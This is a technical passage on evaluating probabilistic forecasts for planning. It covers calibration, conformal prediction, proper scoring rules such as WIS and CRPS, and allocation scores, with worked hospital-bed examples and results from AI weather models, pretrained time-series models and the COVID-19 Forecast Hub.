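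Weekly coverage also isn't enough to calculate the chance of getting through a whole season without a shortage. Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove in *Foundation Model Forecasts* that separate distributions for each period cannot determine the probability of events that depend on several periods together. If a district provides for the calibrated 0.95 quantile of need in each of 13 winter weeks, its chance of avoiding any shortage is 51% if the weeks are independent, but 95% if need exceeds that quantile either in all 13 weeks or in none. To tell which figure is closer, the planner needs simulated paths for the whole winter.

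### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a forecaster's past errors into a margin with guaranteed coverage. Suppose the district has 99 past errors and wants an 80% chance of covering next week's need. It sorts the errors from lowest to highest and adds the 80th to its new forecast. If next week's error comes from the same process as the past errors, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when ranked with them, so it has an 80% chance of being no larger than the 80th. The method works with any forecaster and doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve.

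It does require exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the errors is equally likely. Time series often break this assumption because flu seasons, recessions and changes in trend make neighbouring errors similar. An interval based on American utilities' errors before 1973 would probably have been far too narrow for the years that followed.

Even when the assumption holds, the basic method guarantees coverage only on average. If the district's errors have a spread of 10 in the summer half of the year and 30 in the winter half, a margin of 14 beds covers need in 80% of all weeks, but in 92% of summer weeks and only 68% of winter weeks. Calculating a separate margin for each season would solve this problem, but each margin would be based on half as many errors. Perez-Diaz and colleagues add that conformal methods guarantee coverage without giving calibrated probabilities of events, so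 a planner can't use the methods' output directly in the cost-loss rule.

### Calibration for particular decisions

*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that when forecasts are fully calibrated, the best way to choose actions based on them is to treat them as correct, whatever the planner's payoffs. But full calibration is hard to check when there are many possible outcomes. If a forecaster gives each patient a set of probabilities for seven diseases, hardly any two patients receive the same set, so there is no group in which to compare the probabilities with what happened.

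Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, proposed a weaker condition called decision calibration. Let $\ell$ be a planner's loss, $\delta$ a rule that turns a forecast $\hat{p}$ into an action, $Y$ the real outcome and $\hat{Y}$ an imaginary outcome drawn from the forecast. A forecaster is decision calibrated for a set of losses if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\hat{Y}, \delta(\hat{p}))\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat{p}))\bigr]$$

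for every loss in the set and every rule that would be best for one of those losses. The left side is the average loss that planners calculate from the forecasts, and the right side is the average loss they suffer. The condition has two benefits for planners whose losses are in the set. They can know in advance what their plans will cost on average, and they cannot do better by using a rule designed for someone else's losses. The overconfident bed forecaster fails this test, since the district expects to pay 21.0 and pays 28.7.

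Zhao and colleagues showed that the data needed to check full calibration can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, but checking decision calibration takes far less data if planners choose among a limited number of actions. Their correction method groups forecasts by the action each would lead to and searches for the grouping in which average forecasts and average outcomes differ most. It then shifts the forecasts to close that gap and repeats.

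They tested the method on a model that classifies skin lesions into seven types. In one example, a hospital used the model's probabilities to decide whether to treat, and its actual losses were generally much higher than the forecasts implied. After the correction, actual and forecast losses almost matched. However, the correction improved the decisions only slightly on average across 500 randomly chosen loss functions. This resembles the bed example, where miscalibration distorted the expected cost much more than the actual cost.

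For decisions that depend on a cutoff, Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues found in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (2021) that average calibration does not guarantee correct cost estimates. Forecasts must be calibrated separately for cases where the planner acts and cases where the planner does not. A district could check this by comparing coverage in weeks when it called the standby team with coverage in other weeks. In tests that included hospital stays and the allocation of aid to poor regions, this stricter condition brought expected costs closer to actual costs, while the quality of decisions stayed similar or improved. Both conditions concern averages over many cases, so they guarantee nothing about an individual patient, and a forecaster who always reports the long-run average satisfies both.

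Later research has examined how much a planner can safely rely on such guarantees. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, considered a planner who wants the best result in the worst case that the guarantee allows. If the forecasts are decision calibrated for that planner, the best policy is to act as if they were correct. With weaker guarantees, the planner should usually act on a more pessimistic forecast. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends decision calibration to a wider class of losses. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) develops measures of miscalibration that put an upper bound on the harm to any decision-maker and that evaluators can estimate from a small sample.

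Preciado (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control*, identifies a weakness in evidence of this kind: errors that cancel under one mix of situations may not cancel under another, even if the forecaster and the planner's rule stay the same. For a hospital, a record built over mild winters might be a poor guide to severe ones. Preciado also used a simulation to compare a general-purpose correction with one tailored to the decision. The general correction reduced expected cost by 3.2% and the tailored one by 2.6%, and the general one did better in all 200 repetitions. The data were synthetic, but the result is a reason to try ordinary recalibration before anything more elaborate.

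### AI weather models

Meteorologists often summarise an ensemble's calibration by dividing its spread by the typical error of its average. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a lower ratio means overconfidence. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026), the main AI model's ratio was within 4% of 1 from the third day onwards for every variable tested. Training on a score for ensembles was not enough to achieve this, because the ensemble became too narrow when the developers removed either of two design features. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports nearly flat rank histograms for another model, meaning that the outcome was about equally likely to fall at any rank among the ensemble's forecasts. At ten days, the two outermost ranks together held 4.6% to 5.2% of cases, against an ideal of 4%.

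Other results are worse. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) built ensembles by making random changes to AI models that normally give a single forecast. The ratios for spatial averages ranged from 0.66 to 3.2 after ten days. *U-Cast* (2026) found its own model overconfident about pressure and surface wind at short to medium horizons, but not about temperature. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined winds in the tropical cyclones of 2025 and found too little spread in two AI models, FGN and GenCast, and too much in the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The overall ratio could be good despite such failures, so *Xaurora* (2026) groups locations by the spread of their forecasts and checks each group separately.

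The comparison most relevant to planners is Kocsis and Baran's, which tested ECMWF's AI and physics-based ensembles against wind speeds measured at 9,246 individual weather stations in autumn 2025. Both ensembles were much too narrow, the AI one more so. On a score that combines calibration and sharpness, both did worse than a forecast made from each station's last 50 observations, which had almost perfect coverage. After statistical correction using the previous 60 days of data, the ensembles clearly beat that forecast up to 11 days ahead, and the difference between the AI and physics-based ensembles nearly disappeared.

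The two favourable studies compared their models with weather data on a grid, while Kocsis and Baran used stations, where hills and buildings affect the wind. Differences between models and variables may also explain some of the contrast. A wind-farm operator should test a forecast at the wind farm, since good calibration on a global grid doesn't ensure good calibration there.

### Pretrained time-series models

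Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy: Are Time Series Foundation Models Well-Calibrated?*, tested five pretrained models on six datasets, including shop sales and crime. They measured the average gap between a quantile's stated level and the share of outcomes that fell at or below it. If 75% or 85% of outcomes fall at or below a stated 0.8 quantile, for example, the gap is 5 percentage points. The pretrained models' gaps were mostly close to 5 points or below, except on patent data, where every method did badly. Two older methods, ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS, had larger gaps and were consistently underconfident. The pretrained models showed no general tendency toward overconfidence or underconfidence at short horizons, but some became overconfident at long horizons, namely those that fed their own predictions back in as data.

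*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* covered 14 models and 55 datasets and measured the gap in three ways. The table gives averages for six of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | All forecasts together | Each horizon separately | Each horizon, by forecast value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
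| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial-Base | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

The left column agrees fairly well with Adler and colleagues' results for the better models. The gaps grow when errors at different horizons, or at high and low forecast values, can no longer cancel. Part of the increase in the last column is noise from dividing the data more finely, and allowing for it reduces Moirai-Large's increase from 4.5 points to 2.5. Sundial's problem is simpler, since its 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes.

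The study then recalibrated each model by relabelling its quantiles, as the district did when it used the stated 0.87 quantile as its 0.8 quantile. The researchers learned the new labels from the earliest fifth of the forecasts and tested them on the rest. The gap for all forecasts together shrank by 37% on average, but the gap by forecast value shrank by only 15%. Relabelling raised the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily traffic in Seattle from 77% to 91%. It did almost nothing for the exaggerated pollution peaks, because it makes the same change to every forecast. When the researchers learned the labels from randomly chosen periods, the overall gap shrank by 67%, which suggests that some of the miscalibration changed over time. Planners can learn only from the past, so 37% is the more realistic figure.

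## Proper scoring rules and the decisions behind them

A scoring rule gives the whole forecast distribution a single penalty once the outcome is known. A lower penalty is better, and both poor calibration and lack of information raise it. Calibration checks don't measure how much a forecaster knows, and measures such as mean absolute error use only one number from each forecast.

### Honest reports

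Suppose a forecaster believes that the outcome $Y$ follows the distribution $G$. Let $S(F, y)$ be the penalty for reporting $F$ when the outcome is $y$. The scoring rule is proper if no other report has a lower expected penalty than the forecaster's true belief:

$$\mathbb{E}_G\bigl[S(G,Y)\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}_G\bigl[S(F,Y)\bigr] \quad\text{for every } F$$

It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

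The Brier score, for yes-or-no events, is the squared difference between the stated probability $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster believes the probability is $p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster cannot control the last term, and the one before it is zero only when $q = p$, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Counting how often a forecast falls on the wrong side of 50% is proper but not strictly so, as Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) note in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*. Under that count, a forecaster who believes the probability is 60% has the same expected score whether they report 60% or 99%.

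Sensible-looking changes can make a score improper. A district that cares most about surges in patients might double the Brier penalty whenever a surge happens. The forecaster's best report is then $2p/(1+p)$, so one who believes the chance is 15% should report 26%. If the district calls its standby team at any probability above 20%, it will call the team when it shouldn't. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that impatience has a similar effect when forecasters receive their reward as soon as an event happens, because early outcomes then count for more. They found strong evidence in data from a forecasting tournament that people respond to this incentive, probably by overstating the chance that events will happen early. Impatience does not cause this problem in forecasts of next week's bed need, which can be checked on a fixed date.

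FluSight, the American flu forecasting challenge, also used an improper score until the 2018/19 season. According to Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, the score gave forecasters credit for probability placed close to the outcome as well as on it. The organisers wanted a measure that practitioners could understand, but the rule gave forecasters a reason to misstate their beliefs.

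### Scoring a bed forecast by hand

For a forecast $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$, the quantile score is

$$\text{QS}_\tau(q,y) = \begin{cases} 2\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y > q \\ 2(1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y \le q \end{cases}$$

Some authors leave out the factor of 2. With it, the score for the median is the absolute error.

The interval score applies to an interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, with equal chances of missing on either side:

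$$\text{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,l-y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\,y-u)$$

The forecaster pays for the width of the interval and pays again, at a steep rate, if the outcome falls outside it. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines $K$ such intervals with the median $m$:

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\frac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

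This equals the plain average of the quantile scores for the median and the ends of all the intervals. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the average to every quantile level:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_0^1 \text{QS}_\tau\bigl(F^{-1}(\tau),y\bigr)\,d\tau = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2dx$$

Here $F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the forecast quantile at level $\tau$. The second form adds up the Brier scores for the event "need is at most $x$" over every possible $x$.

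Take the district's usual forecast, a bell curve with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, in a week when it turns out to need 130 beds. With the quantiles rounded to whole beds, the scores are:

| Quantile level | Forecast | Distance from 130 | Quantile score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74 | 56 | 11.2 |
| 0.25 | 87 | 43 | 21.5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 30.0 |
| 0.75 | 113 | 17 | 25.5 |
| 0.9 | 126 | 4 | 7.2 |

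Their average, the WIS, is 19.1, and the interval formula gives the same answer. The 80% interval is 52 beds wide and misses by 4, so it scores 52 + 10 × 4 = 92. The 50% interval is 26 beds wide and misses by 17, so it scores 26 + 4 × 17 = 94. The WIS is then (15 + 0.1 × 92 + 0.25 × 94)/2.5 = 19.1, of which 4.7 comes from the width of the intervals and 14.4 from need being higher than forecast. The CRPS, which uses the whole bell curve, is 19.9.

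A forecaster who reported only the number 100 would score 30 that week, because WIS and CRPS both equal the absolute error when a forecast has no spread. Over many weeks, the point forecast would average 16.0 and the full distribution 11.3, so these scores reward a forecaster for stating uncertainty correctly.

Proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of the number of beds a hospital will need. One has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the other a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27, and the hospital then needs 190. The first forecast gets a slightly better logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to exactly 190, because its spread is wider. The second gets a better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because its quantiles are closer to 190. A hospital that provided for the 0.95 quantile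 would have had 118 beds with the first forecast and 128 with the second, so the forecast with the better WIS would also have left it with a smaller shortage. Bracher and colleagues add that the logarithmic score may be more suitable where a single badly misguided forecast would have very serious consequences.

### From the planner's cost to the score

*EpiFlow* (2026) calls WIS the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting, but the usual WIS weights are not based on any particular public-health decision. According to Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, forecasters adopted these weights because they make WIS approximate the CRPS.

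Gerding and colleagues, whose main subject is dividing scarce supplies among regions, describe how to build a score from a decision. The evaluator specifies the planner's loss function, finds the action that would be best if the forecast were right, and scores the forecast by the loss that action causes. Any such score is proper, because a forecaster who believes $G$ expects the smallest loss from the action that is best under $G$, and reporting $G$ leads the planner to take that action.

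For the newsvendor problem, the best action is to provide the quantile $q$ at the critical ratio $\tau$. Once need is known, the loss is

$$c_{\text{short}}\max(0,\,y-q) + c_{\text{surplus}}\max(0,\,q-y) = \frac{c_{\text{short}}+c_{\text{surplus}}}{2}\;\text{QS}_\tau(q,y)$$

The two sides are equal because $\tau$ times the sum of the two costs is the shortage cost, and $1-\tau$ times the sum is the surplus cost. In the week when the district needed 130 beds, it had opened only 117, and the shortage of 13 beds cost it 52. The 0.8 quantile score is 2 × 0.8 × 13 = 20.8, and multiplying by 5/2 gives the same 52.

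This loss is the avoidable part of a planner's spending. Suppose a planner buys each unit for $C$ and loses $L$ for each unit of unmet need. A planner who knew the need $y$ in advance would spend $Cy$. Subtracting $Cy$ from the actual spending leaves a cost of $C$ for each surplus unit and $L - C$ for each missing unit, so the critical ratio is $1 - C/L$.

If a large group of planners has critical ratios spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each planner's shortage and surplus costs add up to 2, the group's average avoidable cost is the CRPS. This is because each planner's avoidable cost is the quantile score at their own ratio, a connection Gneiting and Ranjan made in 2011. The CRPS gives a planner with a critical ratio of 0.2 as much weight as one with a ratio of 0.8, although few hospitals would consider an empty bed four times as bad as a missing one. It also gives the upper tail little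 influence. For a correct bell-curve forecast, quantile levels above 0.9 contribute 3.5% of the expected CRPS, and levels above 0.95 contribute 1%.

### A better score and a worse plan

Because of this, a hospital that must rarely run short can choose the wrong forecaster if it relies on the CRPS. Suppose one forecaster knows each week's expected need but states a spread of 12 when the true spread is 20. Another has less information, so need varies around its forecasts with a spread of 22, but it states that spread correctly. The overconfident forecaster has the better expected CRPS, 11.8 against 12.4. An empty bed costs 1, and the expected weekly costs are:

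| Cost of a missing bed | Critical ratio | Overconfident forecaster | Less informed forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 16.0 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 29.7 | 30.8 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 53.9 | 45.4 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 101.9 | 58.6 |

Using the overconfident forecaster costs less at critical ratios between about 0.15 and 0.85, which make up 70% of the range the CRPS averages over. But a hospital that provided for this forecaster's 0.95 quantile would run short in 16% of weeks. As the forecasts stand, such a hospital should choose the less informed forecaster.

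A hospital that knows its critical ratio can simply use the quantile score at that level. If it knows only that the ratio is somewhere between 0.9 and 0.99, it can average the quantile scores over that range. This is a quantile-weighted CRPS. The threshold-weighted CRPS instead gives more weight to particular amounts of need:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2\,w(x)\,dx$$

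It suits a district that has to open an emergency ward when it needs more than a fixed number of beds, such as 130. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) notes that this score stays proper whatever the weights. The evaluator must choose the weights in advance and apply them to every forecast. Multiplying the whole score by a weight that depends on the outcome, as in the surge example, makes it improper.

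Meteorologists use threshold weights to judge forecasts of extreme weather without looking only at days when extremes occurred. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) cites a comparison in which meteorologists beat automated guidance on extreme temperatures, as measured by a threshold-weighted squared error. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) considers quantile weights generally less useful, because they emphasise part of the forecast distribution rather than particular outcomes. That objection is fair for dangerous heat or wind, but a planner with known costs per unit acts on a quantile, so quantile weights match the planner's decision better.

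### Murphy diagrams

When planners' costs differ or are unknown, an evaluator can plot a forecast's losses across the range of possible costs. For yes-or-no events, let $\theta$ be the planner's cost-loss ratio, the probability above which it pays to act, and measure losses in units of the loss that acting prevents. The avoidable loss is $\theta$ if the planner acts and the event does not occur, $1-\theta$ if the event occurs and the planner has not acted, and zero otherwise. Every proper score for event probabilities is a weighted average of these losses over $\theta$, and the Brier score weights every value of $\theta$ equally.

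In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) extend this result to forecasts of means and quantiles, and recommend plotting each forecaster's average loss against $\theta$ in what they call a Murphy diagram. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster is at least as good for every cost-loss ratio and on every proper score. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on the planner's cost-loss ratio.

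They compared two sources of US recession probabilities over 186 quarters. The professional forecasters in a Federal Reserve survey had lower losses than a statistical model at every $\theta$, though the difference was statistically clear only at low values, where protection is cheap. Part of the advantage came from data published during the quarter, which the model did not use. In forecasts of inflation, the professionals had lower losses than surveyed consumers at some values of $\theta$ and higher losses at others, but neither group was clearly better at any value.

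For a quantile at a fixed level, the horizontal axis shows an amount, not a cost ratio. In the bed example, $\theta$ would be the number of a particular bed, such as the 120th. The diagram shows the average loss from opening that bed when nobody needs it or leaving it closed when someone does. Adding these losses over all beds gives half the quantile score. The diagram is useful where the 150th bed costs much more to staff than the 90th, as long as the ratio of shortage to surplus cost is the same for each. To compare two distributions across critical ratios, a planner can plot the quantile score against $\tau$. For the two forecasters above, those curves cross near 0.15 and 0.85.

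### Whether a score replaces the other checks

A proper score already penalises bias and miscalibration, so separate checks might seem redundant. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, proves that any proper score splits into three parts, and describes the score and its parts as "two sides of the same coin". To estimate the parts, an evaluator calculates three average scores on the same outcomes: $\bar S$ for the original forecasts, $\bar S_C$ for the forecasts after recalibration, and $\bar S_R$ for a constant forecast of the long-run distribution. Then

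$$\bar S = \underbrace{(\bar S - \bar S_C)}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{(\bar S_R - \bar S_C)}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar S_R}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Miscalibration is how much recalibration would improve the forecasts. Discrimination, which Pohle calls resolution, measures how much useful information the forecasts contain. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes and is the same for every forecaster.

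Suppose, as before, that the district's need has a long-run spread of 28 beds, of which a well-informed forecaster can predict enough to leave a spread of 20. Uncertainty is then 15.96, and the expected scores are as follows, apart from rounding:

| Forecaster | CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed and calibrated | 11.28 | 0 | 4.67 |
| Overconfident, states a spread of 12 | 11.84 | 0.56 | 4.67 |
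| Mean 8 beds too low | 12.18 | 0.90 | 4.67 |
| Less informed but calibrated | 12.41 | 0 | 3.55 |
| Reports the long-run distribution | 15.96 | 0 | 0 |

The district can use the total scores to rank the forecasters and the parts of each score to see what to correct. Widening the second forecaster's distributions would lower its score to 11.28, and adding 8 beds to each of the third's forecasts would lower that forecaster's score to the same value. The fourth forecaster needs better data or a better method. Correcting a forecaster can also change which one the hospital should hire. With a shortage cost of 19, using the overconfident forecaster costs 53.9 a week before correction and 41.3 after it, compared with 45.4 for the other forecaster.

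A planner who only has to choose between existing forecasts can rely on the score alone, provided it reflects the planner's costs. However, the score does not measure how often a plan will fall short. Bracher and colleagues compared two flu models over the 2016/17 season. The model with the better weighted interval score (0.25 percentage points against 0.35) had 80% intervals that contained every outcome, while the other model's contained 88% of outcomes. A planner who treated the better-scoring model's intervals as true 80% intervals would have provided too much.

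Calibration is still a poor entry test, since a forecaster who reports the long-run distribution would pass it despite having a CRPS a third higher than the overconfident forecaster's. Pohle gives a similar example in which the predictable and unpredictable parts of an outcome each have a variance of 1. A forecaster who sees the predictable part with noise of variance $v$, and reports it uncorrected, has a mean squared error of $1+v$. Always reporting the long-run average gives an error of 2, so the uncorrected forecast is better only if $v$ is below 1. If the forecaster allows for the noise by moving each forecast towards the average, the error falls to $1 + v/(1+v)$, which is always below 2.

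Real forecasts can need very different repairs, depending on which part of the score is poor. Pohle found no sign of miscalibration in American professional forecasts of growth and inflation. Forecasts for the next quarter were much worse than those for the current quarter because they contained less information, so recalibration would not have helped. In the Bank of England's forecasts, information fell towards zero as the horizon lengthened, and miscalibration often rose at still longer horizons.

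To estimate the parts, the evaluator has to decide which forecasts to group together when recalibrating. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined forecasts of rain in Niamey, Niger, over 86 days. For one forecasting method, changing the number of groups from 9 to 10 or 11 drastically changed the reliability diagram. They propose letting the data determine the groups, assuming that rain does not become less frequent as the stated probability rises. For the European weather centre's ensemble, this put all forecasts between 40% and 81% in one group, and it rained on 48% of those days.

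Whole distributions are harder to group because hardly any two are identical. If each forecast forms its own group, recalibration replaces it with the outcome, and the entire score counts as miscalibration. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, avoid this by assuming that higher forecast distributions go with higher outcomes. An evaluator who recalibrates and scores forecasts on the same short record will still find some miscalibration, even in a perfect forecaster.

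### Why weekly quantiles do not add up to a season

All these scores judge each week separately, but some resources have to last a whole winter. Suppose a hospital buys medicine in autumn for 13 weeks, needs one pack per occupied bed per week, and wants a 95% chance of having enough. Each week's need has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so the weekly 0.95 quantile is 133. Adding 13 of these gives 1,728 packs. If the weeks are independent, the hospital needs only 1,419, because high and low weeks partly cancel. If neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.7, which fades as weeks get further apart, it needs about 1,551. The figure of 1,728 is right only if all the weeks' needs rise and fall together.

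The weekly quantiles are too low to plan for the winter's peak. A hospital that wants a 95% chance of having enough beds in all 13 weeks, if the weeks are independent, needs 153 beds, not the 133 that give a 95% chance in a single week. Bracher and colleagues warn that separate weekly forecasts are often a poor guide to peak demand.

With simulated paths for the whole season, the hospital can add up each path or take its highest week, then read the quantile from the results. Perez-Diaz and colleagues found that two-thirds of the recent pretrained time-series models they surveyed produce only point forecasts or a separate distribution for each period. Users can turn paths into weekly distributions without further assumptions, but they can't do the reverse.

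The energy score is a version of the CRPS for paths:

$$\text{ES}(F,\mathbf{y}) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{X}-\mathbf{y}\rVert - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{X}-\mathbf{X}'\rVert$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ is the list of weekly outcomes, $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{X}'$ are independent paths drawn from the forecast, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared weekly differences. For a single week, the score equals the CRPS. Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend it when a decision depends on several periods together, because it checks the relationship between weeks as well as each week's distribution.

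The energy score can be a weak check on the relationship between weeks. Suppose need in two weeks always rises and falls together, and a forecaster gets each week's distribution right but treats the weeks as independent. The weekly CRPS is the same as for a correct forecast, and the expected energy score is only 7% worse. A planner who uses this forecast to provide for the two-week total at a critical ratio of 0.95 pays 15% more than with a correct one. A hospital that knows it will buy for the season's total should therefore score the forecast quantile of that total directly.

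## Scoring a forecast by the allocation it leads to

The quantile score suits a planner who can buy as many beds as the costs justify. In an epidemic, however, the supply is often fixed. A health ministry may have 15,000 courses of a drug, no prospect of more this month, and fifty regions asking for them. It only has to decide how many courses each region gets, and the best forecast for that decision may not be the best one for deciding how much to buy.

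Gerding and colleagues' method also applies here. It scores a forecast by the loss from the action that would be best if the forecast were right. This score is proper, but usually not strictly proper, because different forecasts that lead to the same action get the same score.

### An equal chance of running short

Suppose a planner has $K$ units to divide among several places, sends $x_i$ to place $i$, and later learns that the need there was $y_i$. Gerding and colleagues treat a unit of unmet need as equally bad wherever it occurs, so the loss is the total unmet need.

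The planner can find the best split by moving one unit at a time until no move lowers expected unmet need. The last unit sent to a place is useful only if need there exceeds the supply. If the chance of that is 40% in one place and 25% in another, moving a unit from the second to the first lowers expected unmet need by 0.15. At the best split, every place has the same chance of running short. Each place therefore gets the same quantile of its own forecast, a rule inventory managers have long known. The quantity for place $i$ is $x_i = F_i^{-1}(\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the level at which the quantities add up to $K$. A computer finds $\tau$ by raising it when the total is below $K$ and lowering it when the total is above.

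For example, two districts each expect to need 100 beds, with a standard deviation of 20 in the first and 40 in the second. A region with 260 beds should send 120 to the first and 140 to the second, which leaves each with a 16% chance of running short. With only 170 beds, it should send 90 and 80. The less predictable district gets more when beds are plentiful and less when they are scarce, because a scarce bed is more likely to be used where need is almost certain to be high.

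Some unmet need is nobody's fault. If the two districts turn out to need 300 beds and the region has 260, at least 40 patients will go without. The allocation score subtracts this unavoidable part:

$$\text{AS} = \sum_i \max(0,\,y_i - x_i) - \max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_i y_i - K\Bigr)$$

The best possible score is zero, which means someone who knew every outcome in advance could not have divided the stock better. The subtracted amount depends only on the stock and the outcomes, so it doesn't affect how forecasters rank over the same weeks. Because the planner hands out the whole stock, the score equals the smaller of total shortage and total surplus across places. A score of 50 during a national shortage therefore means 50 units went unused in some places while other places needed them.

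Gerding and colleagues illustrate the score with forecasts of need in two places. The forecasts are exponential distributions, which are skewed and start at zero, with means of 1 and 4. Every quantile of an exponential distribution is proportional to its mean, so the best split is 1 to 4 however much stock there is. The actual needs turn out to be 1 and 10.

| Stock | Sent to each place | Unmet need | Unavoidable part | Allocation score |
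|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 and 4 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 and 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With 5 units, the forecast gets a perfect score even though it badly underestimated the need in the second place, because every unit is used. With 10, one unit lies idle in the first place while the second is two short. The score is worst, at 1.2, when the stock is 11, exactly the total need, and it is perfect, at zero, for any stock up to 5 or from 12.5 upwards. This is because almost any split uses all of a very short supply, or meets both needs from an ample one.

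### When every forecast is twice as high

Doubling both forecasts, to means of 2 and 8, leaves the best split at one to four, so the allocation score does not change for any stock or outcome.

The doubled forecast is much worse for deciding how much to buy. Suppose the original forecasts are right, a missing unit costs 4 and a surplus unit costs 1. The planner should then buy the 0.8 quantile of each place's forecast distribution, which is 1.61 times the mean if the distribution is exponential. A planner using the original forecasts buys 8.0 units in total, at an expected cost of 8.0. A planner using the doubled forecasts buys 16.1 units, which raises the expected cost by half, to 12.1. A ministry that first buys a stock and then divides it should score its forecasters separately on each decision.

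A shared proportional bias is harmless to the split only if the forecasts for different places have the same shape and differ only in scale. The two districts above don't meet this condition, because one is less predictable than the other. If their forecasts double, to means of 200 and standard deviations of 40 and 80, the region's 260 beds seem scarce, and it sends 153 to the first district and 107 to the second instead of the correct 120 and 140. Expected unmet need rises from 5.0 beds to 12.9. An evaluator who knows that a forecaster is 20% too high everywhere therefore can't assume that the split will be right.

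### American hospitals in the Omicron wave

Gerding and colleagues tried the score on forecasts of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions that teams had submitted to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in the winter of 2021–22. The forecasts were made 14 days ahead and covered all fifty states and Washington, DC. They assumed a stock of 15,000 units, with each admitted patient needing one. That would have been too little at the peak of the Omicron wave and more than enough before and after it.

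They also scored a split that uses no forecast and gives each state the same amount per person. The table shows results for 3 January 2022, near the national peak, and averages over 13 weeks. Lower values are better throughout, and the weighted interval score (WIS) is an average over states.

| Method | Allocation score, 3 January | WIS, 3 January | Allocation score, 13 weeks | WIS, 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
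| COVIDhub-ensemble | 873 | 159 | 389 | 70 |
| Equal amount per head | 865 | – | 464 | – |
| COVIDhub-trained_ensemble | 1,089 | 169 | 483 | 87 |
| CU-select | 669 | 133 | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 129 | 526 | 67 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 1,175 | 170 | 594 | 93 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 | 643 | 112 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 1,084 | 169 | 707 | 116 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 1,034 | 164 | 929 | 110 |
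| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 | 1,473 | 155 |

On 3 January, JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of the ten models that forecast that day, but the third-worst allocation score. (The tenth model, UVA-Ensemble, was last on both measures and did not forecast every week.) Bucky's forecasts were closer to the outcome in many states, and its wide intervals contained the outcome more often. But an allocation based on its forecasts would have sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan, and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were too low, which worsened its WIS, but it better predicted how need would compare between states, so it had the best allocation score.

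The two measures disagree much less over the whole period than on 3 January. The rank correlation between allocation score and WIS is 0.83 over the 13 weeks for the models in the table, compared with about 0.3 on 3 January for all ten models. USC-SI_kJalpha had the best WIS that day and the worst over the 13 weeks. A ministry that chose its forecaster by average WIS would still usually have divided the stock reasonably well.

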